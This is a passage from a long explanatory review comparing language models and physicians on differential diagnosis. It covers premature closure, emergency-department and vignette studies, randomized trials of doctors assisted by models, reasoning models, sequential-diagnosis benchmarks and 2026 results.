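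Premature closure may still have contributed. A model that strongly favors one diagnosis could exclude the alternatives too quickly, even when the question allows several. But careless exclusion, overlong lists and disagreement with the answer key would produce the same failure rate. *From Hindsight to Foresight* also found that uncertainty did not collapse on average when the evidence was chosen prospectively.

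The Mass General Brigham researchers may already have the data to test for premature closure, or settling on one answer too early. Their evaluators matched every reply to the Manual's options, including roughly 1,900 differential lists (about 30 questions, 21 models and three runs). Premature closure would be a good explanation if the models mostly left out correct conditions, seldom added wrong ones, and usually kept the disease they later named as the final diagnosis, but not if they added as many conditions as they missed.

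## How chatbots and doctors compare before test results are in

Rao and colleagues did not design the Mass General Brigham test to compare models with people, and no doctors took it. So their contrast between models and clinicians who keep several possibilities open has to rest on other research into how doctors make mistakes and how doctors and models perform on the same cases.

### Premature closure in doctors

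Researchers were studying premature closure in doctors long before chatbots were used for diagnosis. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber et al., 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety cases involved an injury, and 33 of those patients died.

Most errors had several causes. Faulty thinking contributed to 74% of them, and organizational problems such as poor communication contributed to 65%. Premature closure was the most common cause, and lack of knowledge was rarely the problem.

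Later studies found similar results. In the survey *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, doctors who reflected on their own mistakes most often recognized anchoring, premature closure and availability bias (favoring whatever comes to mind easily). *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* also lists premature closure among the most common of seven kinds of thinking error.

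Doctors sometimes settle on a diagnosis too early, in some cases with terrible results, but these studies can't show how often. Graber looked only at errors, which leaves out doctors who stopped early and happened to be right. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, also warns of hindsight bias in this kind of research. An investigator who knows that the patient had a clot in the lung will easily spot the moment when the doctor should have thought of one.

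Research on doctors also shares a weakness with the research on models. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier researchers usually inferred premature closure instead of measuring it, in some cases from incomplete lists. Rao and colleagues made a similar inference from their scores.

Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe it directly. They gave 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 written cases, some containing a conspicuous but misleading detail. Some wrong answers could be traced to these details, such as "recurrent prostate cancer" for a patient with cirrhosis of the liver who had previously had prostate cancer.

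The students' average accuracy was 27% without a misleading detail, 17% when the detail came at the end of the case and 11% when it came at the beginning. They also read faster when it came at the beginning (0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49), which may suggest they had already made up their minds. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the students may instead have been reading to confirm their first idea. The instructions told them to work quickly and said that first impressions are often correct, which probably encouraged the behavior the researchers were looking for.

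The models' failure rate can't be compared directly with doctors' error rates, which AHRQ PSNet puts at 10–15% in typical estimates. Those estimates cover wrong diagnoses in ordinary practice, where many patients have familiar conditions and doctors can order tests. In the MSD test, a first list with one condition too many counts as a failure, but a doctor who wrote the same list would not have made a wrong diagnosis.

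### Doctors and a model on the same written cases

On April 30, 2026, 17 days after the Mass General Brigham study appeared, the journal *Science* published a comparison that seemed to contradict it. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with written cases and one with the records of real emergency patients. For the written cases, they used OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of the reasoning model o1. The doctors' answers to most of these cases came from earlier studies.

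One experiment tested o1-preview on 143 case conferences from the New England Journal of Medicine, difficult hospital cases that have been used to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. The model listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of them and chose the right next test in 87.5% of the 136 cases where choosing one made sense. Two doctors judged only 1.5% of its test plans unhelpful.

Three other experiments included the following comparisons. Attending physicians are fully qualified doctors, and residents are still in specialist training.

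| Task | o1-preview | Doctors without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning in 20 teaching cases, share of perfect scores | 78 of 80 | Attending physicians 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
| Dangerous diagnoses listed at triage in 18 of those cases | Median 92% | Not significantly different |
| Management of five cases, median score | 89% | 34% |
| Diagnosis of six unpublished cases, median score | 97% | 74%, not significantly different |

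In the remaining experiment, the model estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test in five cases that 553 clinicians had already answered. It did about as well as the older GPT-4, or slightly better, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more widely.

Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that the model outperformed the physicians in all experiments. The model's advantage on the six unpublished cases was about 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, so the difference could have been due to chance.

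The comparison of dangerous diagnoses is the most relevant to the dispute over differentials. The researchers checked how many of the conditions that a doctor must not miss were on each list at triage, the first quick assessment of a patient, before any tests. Listing these conditions is close to what the MSD Manual recommends. The model included most of them, but not significantly more than attending physicians, residents or GPT-4 did. With only 16 to 18 answers per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. It doesn't support the idea that either doctors or the model keep a much fuller list at this stage.

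### Real patients in an emergency department

The emergency experiment comes closer to real practice. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) describe the method in more detail in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a preprint of the same work. They dropped the word "superhuman" from the title of the *Science* version. They randomly selected patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period and were admitted to the hospital. The final analysis covers 76 patients.

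Each case had three stages, with records taken directly from the hospital's system:

1. At triage, the record contained the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, along with the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis.
2. After the emergency doctor's evaluation, it also contained that doctor's history, examination and reasoning, as well as laboratory results and imaging reports.
3. On admission to a ward or intensive care, it contained the admitting team's notes, including their assessment and plan.

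Only the first stage comes before test results. Even at that stage, someone had already suggested a diagnosis, and at the later stages the treating doctors had written down much of their thinking.

The finished o1 model, GPT-4o and two attending internal medicine physicians read the same records, and each gave a differential of up to five conditions. Two other attending physicians had reviewed each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, to establish the correct diagnosis. They graded the lists without knowing who or what had produced them. The researchers had put all the lists into the same format, and the graders usually said they couldn't tell whether a list came from a person or a model.

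A list succeeded if it contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded with 51 of the 76 patients, while the two physicians succeeded with 42 and 38. On admission, o1 succeeded with only two more patients than the better physician. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not the third.

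They also report that the gap was widest at triage, when information was scarcest, but that is true only for the first physician. For the second, it was slightly wider after the emergency doctor's evaluation, at 15 patients compared with 13 at triage. It is safer to conclude that o1's advantage was similar at the first two stages and shrank once the record was nearly complete.

Still, the two physicians gained 20 to 24 percentage points between triage and admission, while o1 gained about 15. This is roughly the opposite of what you would expect from Rao and colleagues' contrast. If doctors handle early uncertainty better than models do, they should have come closest to o1 at triage, or beaten it, and fallen behind as more information was added to the record.

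The grading involved a lot of judgment. The two graders initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists and settled their differences by discussion. The comparison also depends on two physicians from one specialty, neither of them an emergency doctor, who each had to write more than 200 differentials. Other doctors might have done better or worse.

### What the experts objected to

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praised the paper but thought the press release was too optimistic in saying that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". He said the task was to write a blinded second opinion, and nobody was making decisions in real time or managing a patient.

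This objection limits what the result means for emergency care, but it matters less for differentials, because both the model and the doctors produced a list of possible diagnoses. It does matter that they all worked from text, because the physicians couldn't look at the patient or ask questions. Doctors normally rely on both, and the model can't do either in the same way.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield was more concerned about the patients o1 misdiagnosed. The study does not analyze whether o1's errors were concentrated among, for example, older patients or people who don't speak English. A model that is more accurate on average could still be more dangerous for some groups.

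Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency doctors often need to decide how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them more than they need to identify the exact disease. Adam Rodman, a senior author, said in an interview for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) that the result shows the models' diagnostic performance holds with real clinical data. He does not think it shows that deploying them would improve care. He thinks models are good at combining information that a physician has gathered, but not at much of the gathering, such as examining a patient or phoning people who know them.

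### How this result fits with the failure rate above 80%

GPT-o1 was one of the 21 models in the Mass General Brigham study, so a much better model can't explain the contrast with Brodeur and colleagues' results. The two research teams set out to answer different questions.

The tests differ most in what counted as success. A list needed only to include the patient's actual disease in the Boston emergency test, but had to match the whole answer key in the MSD test.

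The cases also differ. The MSD vignettes are tidy teaching cases with a full history and examination, while the emergency records were messier and, at triage, much shorter. But the emergency patients were all ill enough to need admission, which mostly excluded people with minor or vague complaints, who might have been harder to diagnose.

Only the emergency test had doctors for comparison, so nobody knows how those two doctors would have done on the MSD test. o1 did better than they did but was still unreliable, missing the diagnosis at triage in about a third of patients.

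The two results are therefore compatible, and together they weaken the claim that models are worse than clinicians at the start of a case. The low MSD scores can't establish that claim, and the most direct comparison on real patients favored the models.

### Published hospital cases and members of the public

Google has found a similar advantage with its diagnostic model AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). According to NEJM Journal Watch, Google gave AMIE and board-certified clinicians more than 300 of the New England Journal of Medicine's case conferences. AMIE had only the history of the present illness, while the clinicians also had test results, but AMIE still included the correct diagnosis in its differential more often than unassisted physicians did.

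This is striking because AMIE had less information. But the journal chooses these cases because they are unusual, and a general doctor may never have seen the disease, while a model's training data probably covered it. The cases therefore test broad medical knowledge well, but they are a poor guide to performance in an ordinary clinic. The training data may also have included the cases themselves. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this with o1-preview, which scored 79.8% on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones. The difference was not significant, but the percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest effect.

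Vignettes from everyday care can also favor models when they write longer answers than clinicians. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, reviewers rated five models above clinicians on most aspects of their answers. The models' answers were much longer, which left more room for extra diagnoses and safety advice. The researchers found little irrelevant content in them, so the extra length was probably not just padding, but busy clinicians may know more than they write down.

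A model's score when working alone is also a poor guide to how much it helps someone without medical training. Bean and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but members of the public who used the models did no better than a control group.

The models evidently had the knowledge, so something went wrong in the conversation. A person may leave out an important symptom because it seems unrelated, or may not recognize the right suggestion among several others. Neither problem arises in the MSD test. Vignette scores, good or bad, therefore don't reliably predict what will happen when people use a chatbot at home.

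### Whether doctors do better with a model at hand

The first major trial with doctors found little benefit, although doctors should find it easier to describe a case and judge the reply. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* gives the adjusted difference as 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8.

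GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, better than the doctors, but having access to it hardly helped them. One suggested explanation, which the trial did not test, was that the doctors weren't skilled at prompting it. The cases included test results, so the trial was not specifically about the early stage of diagnosis.

Several newer randomized trials of open-ended diagnostic reasoning with such help are more encouraging, although *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) still describes this trial as the only one.

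In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues responded to the 2024 result by setting up a version of GPT-4 to work through cases together with a doctor. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that trial and reports a new one. In the new trial, 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, gave up to three diagnoses for complex cases, with or without suggestions from GPT-5.

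| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, diagnostic accuracy | 75% | 82% and 85% in two workflows | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, right diagnosis among three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The gain in the kidney trial is large, but its control group had no other resources to consult, whereas doctors in the control groups of the first two trials could look things up. Bentegeac and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of resources probably contributed to their positive result.

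In all three trials, doctors using a model did worse than the model alone. In the kidney trial, this happened because doctors often failed to correct a wrong first answer after GPT-5 suggested the right one. They corrected only 85 of 178 such answers. Some of the other doctors may have been too attached to their own diagnosis, an error called premature closure. But the doctors couldn't know that the suggestion was right, and accepting every suggestion would be dangerous with a worse model. Bad suggestions did little harm in this trial, where only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion.

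Bentegeac and colleagues also report that accuracy within the AI group rose from 25.4% before the suggestions to 57.5% afterwards. Comparing the 57.5% with the control group's 37.2% is fairer, because doctors who knew that help was coming may have put less effort into their first answers.

Training may also help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one.

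*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes the trial that most closely resembles the early stage of a case. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They had to ask their own questions and could request an examination or simple clinic tests, but no scans or laboratory workups. In some consultations, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask.

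The doctors' final three diagnoses included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. The researchers chose difficult cases, so 62.3% is not typical of family doctors. But it shows that experienced doctors often leave the right disease off their list before tests, as the two physicians in Boston did at triage.

The assistant may also have steered doctors towards wrong diagnoses. When its leading suggestions were wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched one of them in 55.8% of consultations where the doctors could see the suggestions and 38.8% where they couldn't. This difference was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to be worrying. The control group again had no outside help, and one author works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

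Seeing a model's differential does not always make doctors more accurate. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, physicians who saw one were only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without AI advice (confidence interval −4.0 to 9.0). This is weaker support for using a model to widen a doctor's list than Barish and colleagues' advice might suggest.

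Chatbots may be more useful for decisions after the diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage five written cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case. Xing suggested to the Science Media Centre that the doctors with GPT-4 may have been deferring to it, because their median score of 41% was almost the same as GPT-4's 42%. Similar medians are weak evidence of deference, since two groups can reach the same score with quite different answers.

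Results from actual care are scarcer. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 systematic review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models. Of the studies that used real-world data, only 19 were randomized trials. The models outperformed people in 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians were more experienced.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest trials with real patients, which enrolled 9,691 people at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI assistant built into the medical record. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

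Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis in the records of officers who had the assistant. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Most of these patients recovered with or without the assistant, so better diagnoses could have changed few outcomes.

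## Whether reasoning, tools and newer models narrow the gap

Succi blames the weak differentials on the models' architecture. If he is right, longer reasoning, lookup tools and newer releases should improve early differentials only a little. The Mass General Brigham study provides some evidence on reasoning and newer releases, but none on tools, because the researchers switched them off.

### Reasoning models and newer releases

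The 11 reasoning models averaged a PrIME-LLM score of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the other ten. Rao and colleagues call the gains "modest but significant". Commentators at Peter Attia MD consider the same difference large, citing its Cohen's d of 2.60. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, and researchers often call anything above 0.8 large.

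Both descriptions are fair. Cohen's d is high mostly because the scores within each group were close together. The PrIME-LLM score behaves roughly like squared accuracy, so scores of 0.76 and 0.67 correspond to accuracies of about 87% and 82%. In the regression on individual questions, which controlled for question type, reasoning models were 4 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval 3 to 5).

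Reasoning may not account for all 4 points. The ten other models were all released by the end of February 2025, but six of the reasoning models came out later, three of them in November or December. Developers also change other things between releases, such as a model's size and training data, so the study was partly comparing older models with newer ones.

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. GPT-5, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-o1 models beat GPT-4o, the two Gemini 3.0 models beat the 1.5 and 2.0 versions, and Grok 4 beat Grok 3. The researchers did not class GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, yet it was among the six leaders, ahead of older reasoning models such as GPT-o1 and DeepSeek R1. A model could therefore reach the top of this ranking without special training in reasoning.

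Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 would be fairer than comparing the group averages. DeepSeek built both on the same base model and released R1 about a month after V3, so most of the difference between their scores should come from R1's reasoning training.

### Higher scores and a narrower gap

A model can improve overall without narrowing the gap between the differential and the final diagnosis. If reasoning added 4 points at every stage, the gap would still be 21 points. The regression gives one average effect of reasoning across all five types of question. Testing whether reasoning narrows the gap would require a separate estimate of its effect at each stage, and the article's main text reports none.

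Rao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the improvements did not resolve the gap. They have good grounds, since the differential remained the weakest stage and every model failed it more than 80% of the time. But the failure rate is a poor way to detect an improvement of a few points. On questions with eight options, if mistakes were independent, raising the share of options a model judges correctly from 75% to 79% would lower its failure rate from about 90% to 85%. Reasoning could therefore have made the lists somewhat better while leaving every model's failure rate above 80%.

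Accuracy on the differential is a better measure of progress than the gap between it and another score. The best models failed only 9% of final-diagnosis questions, so they had much more room to improve on the differential. A stronger model could narrow the gap simply because its final-diagnosis score can't go much higher. Claude 4.5 Opus was 5 points less accurate on the differential than on testing, compared with 8 points for all 21 models, but the confidence intervals overlap.

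### Which models ran with reasoning switched on

Rao and colleagues used default settings, with optional reasoning off, but did not list the models this affected. The 11 reasoning models work in different ways.

| Models | What a user can change | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1, GPT-o1-Pro, GPT-o3-Mini, DeepSeek R1, Grok 4 | No off switch, though some let the user adjust the effort | Reasoning on |
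| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Gemini 3.0 Pro | The amount of reasoning, in some cases down to almost nothing | Reasoning on |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Opus | Whether the model uses "extended thinking" before it answers | Reasoning off |

By default, nine of the 11 models reason before answering. The researchers' statement probably means that only the two Claude models ran without reasoning. The researchers may also have set GPT-5 and the Gemini models to minimum reasoning, since they describe optional reasoning as disabled in their limitations section, but those would not have been the default settings.

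The comparison between the two groups does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning group probably includes two models that did not use their reasoning mode. This may make the benefit look smaller than it is. One of these models, Claude 4.5 Opus, was still among the six leaders, as was GPT-4.5. Both apparently answered without a separate reasoning step, so part of the recent progress must come from something else.

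GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0 Pro most likely reasoned through each case before answering, and they still failed more than 80% of the differential questions. This weakens the argument that the models did badly because the researchers had switched their reasoning off. Extended thinking might help the Claude models, but the results for the other companies' models suggest that it would not lower their failure rate much.

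Researchers could test the effect of extended thinking directly by giving Claude 4.5 Opus the 30 or so differential questions with it on and then off. Three runs in each setting would produce only about 180 answers to mark.

### Systems that choose their own questions and tests

In the MSD vignettes, models received the test results whether or not they had asked for the right tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, instead turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into exercises in which a doctor or a model has to request every piece of information.

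A case starts with two or three sentences, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and swollen, bleeding tonsils who has not improved on antimicrobial drugs. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis, which ends the case. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the request covers. If someone orders a test that the original patient never had, it makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

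Another model scores the final answer against the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. Scores of at least 4 count as correct, meaning that treatment would be largely the same. The researchers also add up the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

They used the benchmark to test the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor lists the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another picks tests that would distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work.

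| Who made the diagnosis | Correct final diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians were generalists working on rare and confusing cases, and they could not use search engines or consult colleagues, so their 19.9% accuracy is weak evidence of how well physicians diagnose in ordinary practice. The result for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, is more relevant to the Mass General Brigham findings. The model started with less information than the MSD vignettes provide and had to choose its own tests, but it reached the right diagnosis in more than three-quarters of the cases. So a model can sometimes reach the right final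 diagnosis without someone else choosing the tests.

Nori and colleagues also reviewed cases where o3 and MAI-DxO disagreed, and found that o3 often seemed to stick to its first hypothesis, which is part of what worries Rao and colleagues. One patient, in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. By itself, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in a hospital from the first round, checked for hand sanitizer exposure, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

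The researchers chose this one case as an illustration. Across the whole benchmark, the panel without a budget limit cut costs by 40% but raised o3's accuracy by only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Most weaker models gained more, and the average improvement was 11 points. If o3's main problem had been settling on one answer too early, a panel member whose job was to argue against the leading diagnosis should have helped it more.

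The benchmark scores only the final diagnosis, so it can't show whether MAI-DxO would do better on the MSD differential. MAI-DxO might do badly there, because its running list has three conditions and would fail any question with four or more correct options. Three were enough for its panel to get about 80% of the benchmark cases right because the panel could replace them as results came in. A complete first list may matter less when a system can keep revising it.

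Microsoft's researchers published a later version of this work in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases and 80% of a separate set of emergency department cases. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, a more cautious claim than the fourfold advantage reported in the 2025 paper. The tests were still simulations, and EconoTimes says that Microsoft plans a hospital study and that the work has not yet established any effect on patients.

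### Guidelines, patient records and prompts

Other research systems can look things up or talk to a patient. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, collects several comparisons with doctors. The first four systems in this table are Google's, and the last is an agent built on OpenAI models that works through hospital records by itself.

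| Task | Doctors | AI | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 published hospital cases | 44.4% | 59.1% | Right diagnosis among ten |
| 159 text consultations with patient actors | 76% | 90% | Right diagnosis among three |
| Consultations that included skin images, heart tracings and documents | 68% | 80% | Right diagnosis among three |
| 100 scenarios with several visits, using guidelines and drug references | 72% | 95% | Appropriate management plan at the first visit |
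| 311 emergency cases from hospital records | 78.1% | 87.8% | Right final diagnosis |

The text consultations come closest to the early stage of a case, because the doctor or model had to ask about the symptoms. Both the model and the doctors had the right disease among their top three suggestions more than half the time. But a list counted as correct if it merely included that disease, so none of the first three results contradicts the MSD failure rate.

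The same difference in scoring helps explain some conflicting press coverage. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), David Reich of Mount Sinai Health System says the emergency department study of o1 shows "just how much things have improved". The article adds that earlier models had trouble with differential diagnosis. But o1 also failed most of the MSD differential questions.

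The evidence on guidelines concerns treatment. In the fourth comparison, Google's system could consult clinical guidelines and drug references, and it produced appropriate treatment plans far more often than the doctors did. It also used a specially trained model, so the guidelines may explain only part of its advantage. Guidelines would probably help less with a first list of diagnoses, since many start from a known or suspected disease.

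The agent in the last comparison had to decide what to look for in the records. It requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, while the doctors requested 38.3%. The 574 cases in the full study covered only eight diagnoses, which makes naming the right one much easier than in a clinic, where patients could have many other conditions.

A simpler remedy would be a prompt that makes a model give a reason for keeping or excluding each option before it answers. No published study seems to have tried this on the MSD questions. Chai and Zomorrodi tried prompts with worked examples on cases from the Manual and concluded that better prompting does not help with every task. The safety prompt that Handler and colleagues tested made models more willing to hold back, but it was not designed to produce a fuller list.

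Any such test would also need a suitable way to score the list. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* describes a promising one. It breaks a model's reasoning and an expert's written discussion of the same case into individual points, each consisting of a diagnosis, a piece of evidence, and whether that evidence supports the diagnosis. The score reflects how many of the expert's points appear in the model's reasoning and how many of the model's points appear in the expert's discussion. Unlike a check for the final diagnosis, this method credits a model for including the right alternatives and penalizes it for irrelevant ones.

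### Results from 2026 models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 29 vignettes, or a PrIME-LLM score, for a model released in 2026. Comparable diagnostic results for GPT-6 or Claude Fable do not seem to be available either. Mass General Brigham says the study included the companies' latest models at the time of submission, but the companies have since released stronger ones. The failure rate of more than 80% was therefore measured on models from 2024 and 2025, and the rate for current models on the same questions is unknown.

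The nearest substitute is *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, from July 2026. It tested 32 models, some released in 2026, on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the long-term treatment plan, and the models had to request information one item at a time. A language model scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scoring against a blood cancer specialist's.

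The 32 models averaged 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment recommendations and 43.6% for differential reasoning. Newer models tended to score higher overall (the correlation between release date and score was 0.51), but differential reasoning was the weakest component for every model. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% across the three components.

This is fairly strong evidence that the pattern persisted in the first models of 2026. It doesn't show that these models' early lists of possible diagnoses are as poor as those in the MSD test, because the researchers scored differential reasoning in all three rounds, including after test results had come in. The cases were also much more specialized. By the last round, a model had often identified the right disease but not the exact genetic subtype needed to choose a treatment.

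Models also don't always stick with their first answer. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, about a third were fully correct by the last round, though the share varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.5, which was also in the Mass General Brigham study, corrected all six of its wrong or partly right diagnoses, and Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight. Qwen3 Next 80B, a smaller open model, corrected one of 14. The numbers for each model are small, but the best models could clearly revise a diagnosis when given new information.

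The models were worse at asking for that information. On average, they obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds and only 26% in the last. Models that obtained more also scored higher overall. According to the study's abstract, the dominant failures were stopping the search too soon, anchoring and premature closure. However, the researchers identified thinking errors of any kind in only 89 of the 1,008 answers they examined from the 17 models that showed their full reasoning. Many answers must therefore have lost marks without an obvious error of this sort.

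In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, also from July 2026, models were similarly less accurate on psychiatric cases when they received the information in stages rather than all at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate with full information but lost the most accuracy in the staged version, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost less. Prompts that encouraged models to abstain when unsure helped only a little. The test scored the diagnosis a model committed to, not its list of alternatives, so it shows that newer models handle partial information better but not whether they list more of the right conditions.

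The newest comparison with doctors is more favorable to AI. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Satalkin, 2026) compared eight physicians, a medical system called Doctorina and four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on 150 simulated primary care consultations in Polish. All had to gather information during the consultation. Doctorina's leading diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 82.0% of cases, compared with 57.0% for the physicians. The general-purpose model Kimi K3 came second on diagnosis without a specialized system around it.

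Satalkin also reports a broader measure, which apparently accepts a match with either the reference diagnosis or one of the alternatives in the reference differential. Doctorina reached 97.3% and the physicians 85.0%. This measure is easier to satisfy than the MSD question, since one plausible diagnosis is enough. Doctorina also scored higher on the choice of tests, with 89.4 points out of 100 compared with the physicians' 66.9. This is a more relevant sign of progress than another high score for the final diagnosis, because choosing tests was the second-weakest stage in the MSD study.
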